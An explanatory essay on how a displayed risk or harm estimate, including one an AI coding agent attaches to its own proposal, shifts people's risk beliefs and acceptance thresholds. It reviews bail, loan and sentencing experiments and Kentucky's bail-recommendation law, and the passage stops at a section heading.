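# Does attaching a numerical harm estimate to an AI recommendation change what people accept?

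## What a displayed risk number can change

People who grant loans, set bail, accept organs for transplant or choose medical treatments often see a number for the probability of a bad outcome. For decades these numbers came from checklists and statistical formulas. AI systems can now attach similar numbers to their own proposals, and the person approving a proposal may read the number first. Few researchers have tested how people react to an AI system's own estimate of harm, so most of the evidence concerns the older kind of score.

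Some AI coding assistants can edit files and run commands but need the programmer's consent for some steps. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for instance, asks for approval before it edits files outside its workspace or runs a command that requires network access. Suppose such an assistant proposes a command that will update a live customer database, and adds "7% chance of harm". The programmer can accept or refuse the command.

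*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers estimating, while an AI system runs, a bound on the probability that it will violate a given safety specification. The bound would serve as a guardrail against dangerous actions. If a person reads the figure and makes the choice, the result also depends on how the figure affects that person's decision.

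### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The 7% is a prediction, because it concerns what will happen, and more specifically a *harm estimate*, which gives the probability, and sometimes the size, of the harm that could follow if someone accepts a recommendation. The broader term, *risk score*, covers any number computed from data that expresses how likely a bad outcome is, as a probability, a point total or a rank. "Run this command" is a *recommendation*, meaning advice on what to do. The programmer decides whether to follow it, and a refusal would be an *override*, a decision that departs from what the tool recommends.

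Albright (2025) argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation adds a value judgment to a prediction, so the same prediction can support many different recommendations. In Albright's view, people hide this difference when they call both "the algorithm", as they often do. For example, if one company tells its staff to approve anything under a 10% risk and another tells its staff to refuse anything over 1%, a case with a 7% risk would be approved at the first company and refused at the second.

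In practice, a risk estimate and a recommendation can be hard to separate. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to order a test, even if the software offers no advice. The coding assistant's message is odder still, because it both recommends acceptance and gives a reason to hesitate.

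### The acceptance threshold

Let *p* be the *perceived risk*: how likely the decision-maker believes the harm to be, whatever number the screen displays. Let *H* be the cost of the harm and *B* the benefit of accepting, in the same units. Accepting makes sense when the expected cost is smaller than the benefit:

p × H < B

Dividing both sides by H gives the *acceptance threshold*, the highest perceived risk at which the person still accepts:

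p* = B / H

If the database update is worth 2 units and the harm would be a loss of 40, the threshold is 2/40, or 5%. A programmer who believes the 7% estimate faces an expected loss of 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 for a benefit of 2, and should refuse. But the message "7% chance of harm" gives no value for H, the size of the harm. If the worst outcome were a broken test file, with a loss of 10 units, the threshold would be 20% and the same 7% risk would be easy to accept.

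The rule has a long history in medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat immediately above the higher one, and test first in between. The programmer can similarly look more closely at the command before deciding. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic version without a test, which advises treatment once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. A high probability favors acting in the doctor's case and not acting in the programmer's, but both rules weigh a probability against the same kind of trade-off.

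If the harm would also wipe out the benefit, the programmer gains B only when nothing goes wrong, and the threshold becomes B/(B + H), which is 2/42 or about 4.8%. McLaughlin and Spiess use this form. The change in formula hardly matters for rare and severe harms.

Values affect the decision through B and H. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a particular patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. A programmer who counts harms double has an H of 80 and a threshold of 2.5%. So two people can both believe a 4% estimate, and one can accept the recommendation while the other refuses it, without either making a mistake.

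Real people only loosely fit this model of how a consistent person should decide. Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that the model is little used in clinics because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inferring thresholds from behavior. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, split a decision into a stage that produces a perceived risk and a stage that weighs this risk against everything else. They describe the second stage by the probability of refusal at each level of perceived risk. That probability tends to rise gradually rather than jump at a single threshold, but the level of risk at which people refuse can still shift.

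### How a number moves the estimate

Suppose the programmer had guessed an 8% risk of harm and the screen shows 3%. The programmer may now accept the recommendation because their estimate has fallen below their threshold, which is still 5%.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a displayed number on a person's own estimate. The idea goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own answer. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

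Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. That value can be one they came up with themselves. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ranks anchoring among the most robust and widely replicated findings about human decisions.

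A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, though, and a risk score usually carries some about the case at hand. Moving towards a score may be exactly what a sensible person should do. Researchers measure the movement with the *weight of advice*, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

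A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. A value near 0.5 is reasonable if the advice is honest and independent of the person's own guess. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that puts the usual average at about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners using AI cancer-risk assessments that found about 0.54. The programmer would need a value above 0.6 to move from 8% to below 5%. At 0.54 the programmer's estimate falls only to 5.3%, and at 0.3 to 6.5%. A displayed number can therefore shift a person's estimate considerably without changing their decision.

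Rosbach and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate displayed. The AI's estimate influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Accuracy improved overall, but wrong AI advice overturned initially correct answers at a rate of about 7%. The experts were judging a proportion visible in a picture rather than the chance of a future harm, and the researchers did not ask them to accept or refuse anything.

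Advice changes people's beliefs less when it agrees with them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants gave their beliefs before and after an AI recommended "over 21" or "under 21" for an image. Those who already leaned far enough towards the AI's answer barely changed their beliefs on average, while those whom the AI contradicted changed theirs more. If harm estimates work the same way, an estimate of 7% will most affect the beliefs of people who expected a very different number.

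### How a number moves the threshold

Suppose the programmer sees the 7%, believes it, and accepts anyway. If their acceptance threshold was 5% before, it has risen to at least 7%. *Loosening* is a rise in this threshold and *tightening* is a fall. A change in the person's view of B or H can cause either.

Blame is one component of H that a recommendation can plausibly change. In Albright's model, a judge can lose only reputation, and loses less of it for a mistake that followed a recommendation, because part of the blame goes to whoever wrote the recommendation. This protection is called *cover*. Suppose 20 of the programmer's 40 units of harm are expected blame, and the assistant's recommendation halves that blame. H then falls to 30, and the threshold rises to 2/30, about 6.7%.

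That is a large loosening, but not quite enough for a programmer who believes the 7% to accept. They would accept only if H were below about 28.6, which would require the expected blame to drop from 20 to under 8.6.

Blame can also have the opposite effect. McLaughlin and Spiess model a person who incurs an extra penalty for a mistake made against a recommendation. Under their formula, the programmer's threshold starts at 4.8%. If the assistant advises against the command, and ignoring that advice would add 10 units of blame if harm followed, the threshold falls to 2/52, about 3.8%. If the assistant advises in favor, and a needless refusal would add a penalty of 1 unit, the threshold rises to 3/43, about 7%. A recorded number might also lower the threshold by itself, since the programmer could be blamed after an accident for having seen a 7% risk and gone ahead.

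*Normalization* occurs when repeated exposure makes a level of risk that once troubled people seem ordinary. It is easy to confuse with learning. If each command carries a true 7% risk of harm, ten acceptances in a row will pass without harm about 48% of the time. A programmer who concludes from such a run that the assistant exaggerates has lowered p, their estimate of the risk, whereas one who still believes the 7% but has stopped minding it has raised p*, the risk they will accept.

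Many tools convert a score into a category. A *cut-off* is the score at which a label, rule or requirement changes. If a company labels commands with a risk of 5% or more "high risk", commands at 4.9% and 5.1% get different labels even though their risks are almost the same. A *label effect* is a change in decisions caused by a case's category, with its underlying risk held fixed.

### Telling the two apart

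An approval log records what people decided. It has no column for what they believed or what they would have tolerated.

| Situation | Perceived risk | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number displayed | 8% | 5% | Refuse |
| 3% displayed and believed | 3% | 5% | Accept |
| 7% displayed and believed | 7% | 5% | Refuse |
| 7% believed, expected blame cut by half | 7% | 6.7% | Refuse |
| 7% believed, expected blame cut by three quarters | 7% | 8% | Accept |

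The two acceptances look identical in the log. The effects can also cancel out. If a displayed number lowers the risk a programmer perceives from 8% to 4%, but also lowers the maximum risk they will accept from 5% to 3.5%, they refuse both before and after seeing it. An analyst who looks only at acceptance rates will conclude that the number had no effect.

In two earlier sentencing experiments, one with 83 law students and one with 340 judges, showing a risk assessment changed the simulated sentences. Green and Chen point out that neither experiment could show whether participants had started to give risk more weight or had only revised their estimates of it. The two changes call for different responses. If an accurate estimate of 3% corrects an inflated guess of 8%, the tool is working as intended. But giving risk more weight changes how people trade safety against liberty, speed or fairness,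 and Green and Chen argue that in government this amounts to a change of policy without democratic deliberation.

The most direct way to tell whether a number changes people's beliefs about risk or the level of risk they will accept is to measure those beliefs separately, as Green and Chen did in simulated bail and loan decisions, and then compare decisions at equal perceived risk. Another is to study a setting where recommendations were introduced while the scores stayed the same, as Albright did in Kentucky's bail courts. If recommendations only convey information, people who already have the score should not react to them, so a reaction suggests a change in the level of risk they will accept.

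Scoring mistakes also help because the displayed number no longer matches the facts of the case, so any effect of the mistake on decisions must come from the number. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used calculation mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that wrongly high or low recommendations changed sentences. Mistaken kidney scores allow the same test in transplantation. Such mistakes don't by themselves separate the effect of the estimate from that of the threshold.

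Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the number. In a randomized trial, the number is shown in a random subset of cases, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. The results can still mislead if the same person handles both groups. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. Such a judge might ignore the scores to treat everyone consistently, or learn a pattern from them and apply it to the odd-numbered cases. Raji and Liu also model judges who follow a tool more when they see it often, and less when it flags too many people or makes visible errors. Under any of these models, results from a trial that shows the score in half the cases may not hold when every case has one. One remedy from economics is to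 give different decision-makers scores in different shares of their cases.

When there is no trial, researchers often rely on two designs. A regression discontinuity compares cases just below a cut-off with cases just above it, assuming that they differ in little besides their label or recommendation. It estimates the effect only for cases near the cut-off. A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a group affected by a new rule with the change in an unaffected group. It depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

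Detecting normalization requires a long time series, because a before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish a lasting jump from a gradual drift. If each person became more willing to accept the same perceived risk as their exposure grew, that would be good evidence of normalization. A gradual rise in the acceptance rate over several years is much weaker evidence, because the cases, the staff and the tool's accuracy may also have changed.

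## Laboratory experiments with bail and loan decisions

Most experiments on risk scores record either what people believe or what they decide. Green and Chen recorded both in May 2020, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They analyzed data from 2,140 participants in the United States. Of these, 1,040 played a judge deciding whether to release criminal defendants before trial, and 1,100 played an official deciding whether to approve government loans for home improvements.

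The risk scores came from statistical models that Green and Chen trained on records of 47,141 defendants and 45,218 borrowers. One model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and the other predicted whether a borrower would default. These are the older kind of score, in which an AI system does not estimate the harm of its own proposal. But the display resembled "7% chance of harm" in that participants saw a percentage, in steps of 10, with no recommendation attached.

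### How the experiment separated belief from decision

In each setting, half of the participants saw the score and half did not. Within each half, three quarters made decisions about 30 people, and the rest predicted the risk for 40 people. Everyone in a setting worked from the same pool of 300 real cases. Participants saw seven facts about each person, such as age, offense and prior arrests for a defendant, or income, credit score and interest rate for a borrower. A tutorial explained what mattered besides risk, including the defendant's liberty and the value of lending to people with low incomes.

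Green and Chen estimated the perceived risk behind each decision by averaging about 18 predictions that other participants made about the same case. Those participants saw the score only if the person making the decision had seen it. Green and Chen did not ask each participant for both a prediction and a decision, because asking for a risk estimate might make someone think more about risk, which was the effect they wanted to measure.

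They then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log-odds of refusal = a + b × (perceived risk) + c × (score shown) + d × (perceived risk) × (score shown)

Refusal here means detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan. If a score changes only people's beliefs, c and d should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk should be equally likely to refuse whether or not they see a score. A positive c means more refusals at every level of perceived risk, and a positive d means that refusals climb faster as perceived risk rises.

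### Results

Without the score, participants put the average loan applicant's risk of default at 38.5%, though only 15.3% of the 300 borrowers had defaulted. The score brought the average down to 24.3% and made the predictions more accurate. If participants had kept the same acceptance threshold, they should have approved more loans. But the rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

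So showing the score produced a tightening, in the sense introduced earlier. Participants who saw it were more likely to reject applicants whom they should have considered fairly safe. At a perceived risk of 30%, the fitted chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

In the bail decisions, seeing the score made participants rely more on perceived risk when deciding whether to detain a defendant. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants became more lenient towards defendants who seemed safe and harsher towards those who seemed dangerous. The score hardly affected the average perceived risk, which fell from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%.

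| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

From Green and Chen's coefficients, we can calculate the perceived risk at which the fitted chance of refusal reaches 50%. For loans, this threshold was about 69% without the score and 52% with it. For bail, it barely changed, from about 46% to 45%, but the chance of refusal rose more steeply around it when the score was shown.

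To estimate how these changes would affect a larger population, Green and Chen simulated decisions about more than 4,000 new people in each setting. If the score had changed only participants' beliefs, the loan rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the simulation also included the change in how participants used those beliefs, the rate rose to 23.2%. In the bail simulation, the same kind of change widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

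Participants seemed unaware of this. After the task, Green and Chen asked decision-makers to divide 100 points among four considerations according to how much each should matter. In the loan setting, people who had seen the score gave 39.3 points to the applicant's likelihood of paying, fewer than the 41.0 given by people who had not seen it.

The bail results seem fairly repeatable, at least with this kind of participant. Green and Chen ran a smaller version of the experiment in December 2019 and repeated it just before the main one to check whether the pandemic had changed people's behavior. Across 100 defendants, the detention rates in the two trials had a correlation of 0.97. Green and Chen didn't report a similar check for loans, where the more surprising result occurred.

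### Did the loan participants become more cautious?

Green and Chen conclude that the score made people in the loan setting more averse to risk. Their appendix considers four other explanations.

Green and Chen reject the explanation that the score made people more confident in their estimates and so more willing to act on them. More confident people should approve more of the applicants who seem safe, but participants who saw the score rejected more applicants at every level of perceived risk. They also reported no more confidence than the other participants. Green and Chen also reject the idea that the score merely added noise to decisions, because the applicants whose perceived risk fell furthest tended to receive more favorable decisions.

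The score may also have made the loans seem less beneficial, though Green and Chen doubt that a risk estimate could have such a large effect on perceived benefits. If it did, people would still have become stricter about approving loans, since the acceptance threshold falls when the benefit falls.

A more serious possibility is that the decision group did not hold the beliefs that Green and Chen assigned to it. Nobody in that group had to give a percentage. People predicted an average default risk of 38.5% for borrowers who default 15% of the time, which suggests that they are poor at putting numbers on this risk. The prediction group may have learned from the score which numbers to use, even if the score made applicants seem no safer to the decision group.

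Green and Chen reply that, among the applicants whose perceived risk fell, almost half were rejected more often when the score was shown. Beliefs about risk could explain this only if the score made these applicants look safer to one group of participants and riskier to the other, which is implausible. But the experiment's size implies only about 40 decisions per applicant in each condition, so an applicant's rejection rate could easily differ by several points by chance. Even if the score had no effect on anyone's true chance of rejection, about half of the applicants would show an increase. The reply rules out that the score moved the two groups' beliefs in opposite directions, but not that it left the decision group's beliefs roughly unchanged.

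### A steady rejection rate

The appendix does not address the possibility that people aim to reject a certain share of applicants. In the loan setting, participants rejected between six and seven of their 30 applicants on average, with or without the score. Someone who thinks about a fifth of applicants should be rejected may pick out the riskiest fifth, however risky they are. If a score makes everyone look safer, that person will still reject the riskiest fifth, and the regression will show more rejections at each level of perceived risk.

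The results fit this explanation closely. In the fitted curves, an applicant at the average perceived risk had about a 14% chance of rejection both without the score (average risk 38.5%) and with it (24.3%), so the shift in the curve offset the fall in perceived risk. These chances are lower than the overall rejection rates because the curves describe a typical participant and applicant.

The results for individual applicants show the same pattern. On Green and Chen's regression line, a 10-point fall in perceived risk went with a 2.8-point *rise* in the rejection rate. The slope of the line implies that rejections fell only for applicants whose perceived risk dropped by more than about 17 points. The average drop was 14 points, so applicants had to improve by more than the average to benefit.

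A steady refusal rate would also help to explain why the two settings differed. Green and Chen leave this question open, but suggest that people may already think hard about risk in bail cases and not in loan cases. A simpler explanation is that the score cut average perceived risk by 14 points for loans and by less than 2 for bail. To keep their refusal rate steady, people would need to move their threshold a lot for loans and hardly at all for bail, and their thresholds did move this way.

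Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people decide cases relative to other cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges and artificial intelligence, and cite a study of asylum judges whose consecutive decisions alternated more than they should have. The study attributes this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other outcome due. A judge who expects grants and denials to balance out will tend to keep both rates steady. The capacity limit that Raji and Liu model could have a similar effect, because a judge with limited room for detention cannot act on every high score.

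None of this shows that Green and Chen's participants had a target rate in mind. The detention rate in the bail setting fell by 2.4 points, more than chance would explain, so participants did not hold it perfectly constant. A direct test would vary the mix of cases, for example by giving one group applicants with half the usual risk of default. People with a fixed threshold would reject far fewer of these applicants, while people with a target rate would reject nearly as many as usual. Green and Chen drew every participant's applicants from the same 300, so their data cannot distinguish between the two.

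Under either explanation, the acceptance threshold fell in the sense defined earlier, provided that people really held the measured beliefs. But the explanations make different predictions for new cases. If a score makes people more cautious, replacing it with a less alarming display might undo the effect. If people instead refuse a steady share of proposals, an AI system that reported lower risks for all its proposals would gain few approvals, because its user would still refuse the ones that looked worst by comparison.

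### Why the bail curve became steeper

A steady refusal rate can shift the curve of decisions against perceived risk sideways, but it doesn't explain why decisions about defendants came to depend more strongly on perceived risk. Averaging might explain this, because Green and Chen measured perceived risk as a group average, and individual predictions varied around it with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Showing everyone the same score probably brings their beliefs closer together, so their decisions would follow the average more closely.

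Suppose every participant always detains defendants whose risk they believe is over 50%. Without a score, beliefs about one defendant are spread evenly from 30% to 90%, so two thirds of participants detain that defendant. Beliefs about a second defendant are spread evenly from 10% to 70%, so one third detain. A score then narrows the ranges to 45–75% and 25–55% but leaves the averages at 60% and 40%. The detention rates become 83% and 17%. Detention now rises much more steeply with risk, although nobody has changed their threshold or started to care more about risk.

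Narrowing people's beliefs about risk would lower detention below the threshold and raise it above, as in the bail results, where the two curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%. This effect cannot explain the loan results, in which refusals rose at every level. It is uncertain whether the score narrowed beliefs, because Green and Chen report the spread of predictions for both conditions together.

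One way around the problem is to ask the same person for both an estimate and an answer. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) did this in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* with 531 Mechanical Turk workers, who read profiles of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each profile, participants estimated the probability that police would arrest the person again within three years and made a yes-or-no prediction. They earned a bonus for accuracy on both questions, so it made sense to answer "yes" whenever their estimate exceeded 50%.

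Only about a third of participants followed that rule consistently. When people put the risk below 50%, they still predicted a new arrest about a quarter of the time. Most had no fixed cut-off. The same person might answer "yes" at 40% for one profile and "no" at 45% for another. The acceptance threshold is therefore better understood as the middle of a range in which a person's answers are unpredictable than as a precise number.

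Fogliato and colleagues also found that people turned their estimates into yes-or-no answers in much the same way with and without a risk score. One would expect this if the steeper bail curve came from averaging over people with different beliefs, since here the researchers knew each person's belief. The comparison is imperfect, though. Predicting an arrest involves no trade-off between safety and liberty, so there was less for a score to change. And asking everyone for a probability may have made the control group focus on risk too, which Green and Chen were trying to avoid.

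### Anchoring to recidivism scores

Fogliato and colleagues also tested whether people rely more on a score when they see it before giving their own answers. One group saw the profile and the score together. The other group gave its own answers, then saw the score and could revise them. If seeing the score before answering creates a stronger anchor, the first group's initial answers should be closer to it.

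People who gave their own estimate before seeing the score finished an average of 13.3 points from it, compared with 16.1 points for people who saw it from the start. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the reverse, and they describe the result as an absence of anchoring. Showing the score first did not bring estimates closer to it, but the score still influenced people's estimates. Those who revised their answers moved an average of 37% of the way towards it, a weight of advice of 0.37, which is slightly above the usual 0.3.

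Participants' yes-or-no answers moved much less. They changed in 10.2% of cases, and agreement with the answer the score implied rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a similar experiment in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. A score can shift most people's estimates by several points without changing most of their answers, because few estimates are close enough to the point where the answer changes.

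Participants made half of their assessments in 10 seconds or less, and about 900 of the 1,438 people who began the survey failed a check of whether they were reading the profiles. They were paid for a short online task, and may have behaved differently from people who face the consequences of their decisions.

Vaccaro and Waldo, whose 2019 work Fogliato and colleagues discuss, tested for anchoring by changing the score itself rather than the order of presentation. They showed participants 40 real defendants from Florida with scores based on COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of committing another crime on a ten-point scale. One group saw every score lowered by three points and the other saw them raised by three, within the limits of the scale. Participants then gave their own ratings of the same defendants, which averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96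 in the group shown raised scores.

Since the profiles were identical, the false scores must have caused the difference. The experiment shows that participants could not detect a three-point error from the facts in the profile. They had no other way to know that the scores were wrong, and it was reasonable for them to give some weight to what looked like a professional tool.

In a separate experiment with 225 people, Vaccaro and Waldo showed the true COMPAS scores to some participants and not to others. The scores did not significantly change the accuracy of people's predictions. Adding a warning that the tool might overstate the risk of minority defendants made no significant difference to accuracy either.

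### Judges sentencing a hypothetical defendant

A number can also affect the decisions of judges, who have training and experience that online workers lack. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to read a case about a defendant convicted of a drug offense and choose probation, jail or prison. Each judge saw one of four versions, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information.

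Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, gives the probability of a jail or prison sentence in each version:

| Defendant | No risk information | Risk information included | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The same information made judges harsher towards one defendant and more lenient towards the other. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the average chance of incarceration across the two defendants was about 53% with or without the information. Judges trying to keep a steady refusal rate across cases can't explain this result, because each judge sentenced only one person.

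Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make a defendant's past crime seem more excusable to a judge but a future crime seem more likely. Without a risk assessment, judges may have thought mainly about blame and treated the poor defendant's hardships as a reason for mercy. The assessment may have drawn their attention to the risk of future crime, which made the same hardships count against him.

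This experiment doesn't show whether the judges' beliefs or their thresholds changed. They may have taken the same risk information as a sign that the poor defendant was more dangerous, or they may have given blame less weight than before. With roughly 85 judges for each version, the individual percentages are uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, although the reversal was statistically reliable.

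Skeem and colleagues warn that their experiment may overstate the effect. They deliberately wrote a case in which either probation or incarceration would have been acceptable, and a small influence can change the decision in such a case. They also expect weaker effects in a courtroom, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on actual bail and sentencing decisions.

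Part of the reason may be that real sentencing decisions depend on much more than risk. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with the decisions of Pennsylvania judges. In drug cases, the judges had incarcerated 68% of people charged with felonies and only 21% of those charged with misdemeanors, even though the two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate (47% and 45%). The judges treated the groups differently because the felonies were more serious, and precise risk estimates would have given them little reason to distinguish between the two.

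## Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky has scored arrested people for risk since 1976. In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation about what judges should do with the score. The scoring method stayed the same, so the law offers a rare chance to study the effect of adding advice to an unchanged prediction. The decisions were also made by real judges, who could lose an election over their mistakes.

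### Money bail and the three risk levels

A judge who sets *money bail* requires an arrested person to pay a sum before leaving jail. The court normally returns the money if the person comes to court. Bail is meant to protect the public and get people to attend their hearings, but those who can't pay stay in jail without having been convicted. Kentucky bans the bail bond companies that post bail for people in most other states. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, and the man spent the next 83 days in jail because he couldn't pay it.

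Albright calls a decision not to require money *lenient bail*. This is the Kentucky version of accepting a risk.

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, fills in a checklist and phones a judge. The judge sets bail within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. From March 2011 to June 2013, the checklist had 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a past misdemeanor conviction added 2. A defendant with both of these, no verified income (1 point), a missed court date (2) and a past felony conviction (1) would have scored 13. Another missed date, in a criminal traffic case, would have brought the score to 14.

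Kentucky's judges never saw a numerical estimate such as "7% chance of harm", which could matter a great deal. Officers converted the point total into a level: low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. They told the judge only the level, and after June 2011 a recommendation came with it.

House Bill 463 required judges to consider the risk level and recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, even just saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone.

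The law recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90% of the total, but judges had been granting it in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching judges' existing habits would have covered scores below 4 rather than scores below 14. The legislature chose the higher cut-off because it wanted fewer people in jail, and nothing in the risk scores required it.

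### Bail changed more than release did

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the law's effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges substantially changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The extra releases came with more missed court dates and more crimes committed before trial. Over the following years, judges returned to their old habits.

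The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The share released by any route, including by paying bail, rose less and fell more steeply. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that among low- and moderate-risk defendants, this share rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its pre-law level within a couple of years.

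Part of the gap between 13 points and 4 is easy to explain. Many people who have to pay bail do pay it, so dropping the requirement frees only those who would have stayed in jail. If 13 more defendants in every hundred left without paying, and only 4 more left at all, then about 9 of the 13 would have got out anyway. (This is only a rough guide, because the 13 points cover all defendants and the 4 points only those at low or moderate risk. It also assumes that judges did not become stricter with other defendants at the same time.)

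The judges' overrides also limited the rise in releases. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen 37 points, from 63% to 100%. It actually rose 4 points, about a ninth as much. Part of the shortfall may reflect a riskier mix of defendants, since the law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, so some of the people easiest to release never reached a judge.

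The median judge followed the recommendation and granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and overrode it for the rest. Some judges granted such release to more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did.

So the recommendation was far from binding, but it could still have had a large effect on the judges' decisions because they had been so strict before.

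### Separating the recommendation from the score

House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long and changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright used more than 130,000 cases from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, when Kentucky calculated the scores the same way, and left out offenses for which the law required police to stop making arrests.

The first comparison is a difference-in-differences, with high-risk defendants as the unaffected group. Lenient bail rose by about 16 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%. The increase appeared as soon as the law took effect and at every score from 0 to 13. It was about 15 points at a score of 0, where judges had already been lenient in 60% of cases, and about 10 points at a score of 13, where they had been lenient in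 18%.

The increase suggests a higher acceptance threshold only if judges already knew the risk levels. Before the law, judges could ignore the levels, and some may have started to hear "low risk" or "moderate risk" only once the law required it. Those judges could have changed their decisions because they now perceived less risk.

Nobody recorded what judges and officers discussed on the phone, so Albright estimated how often judges had used the levels. The estimate relies on the cut-off between 5 and 6 points, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. After the law, defendants just below this cut-off were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Before the law, the difference was 7.9 percentage points. If judges who heard the level reacted to it equally strongly in both periods, they heard it in about 80% of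 cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

The 9.9 points are a label effect. One extra point on a 24-point checklist means a slightly higher risk, but it changed the label from "low" to "moderate", and judges reacted to the label.

Albright then looked at the cut-off between 13 and 14 points, where both the label and the recommendation change:

1. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it.
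2. They had already been 6.5 points more likely before the law, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because fewer of them had felony convictions. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points.
3. Some of the 6.2 points may come from the 20% of cases in which judges had not previously heard the label. The label's full effect at this cut-off can be at most 6.5/0.8 = 8.1 points, so these cases can account for at most 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.6 points.
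4. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges were lenient in 16% of cases at a score of 14, so the increase is roughly 30–40%.

This estimate applies only to defendants near the cut-off, and it is based on limited data. The data cover less than three months before the law, and the 80% figure is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. In Albright's March 2024 draft, the estimate for marginal cases was 50%.

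The other test needs fewer assumptions. Albright looked at misdemeanor defendants with a risk score of 0, about 7% of all cases. They had no convictions, missed court dates or pending charges, and a judge could tell within seconds that they posed little risk. Hearing them called "low risk" for the first time should not have changed a judge's beliefs about them. Even so, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

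This result is hard to explain as a change in perceived risk. The Kentucky judges got advice without any new number and became more lenient. Nearly the reverse happened in Green and Chen's loan experiment, where people saw a number without advice and became stricter at each level of perceived risk.

### How advice could move a threshold

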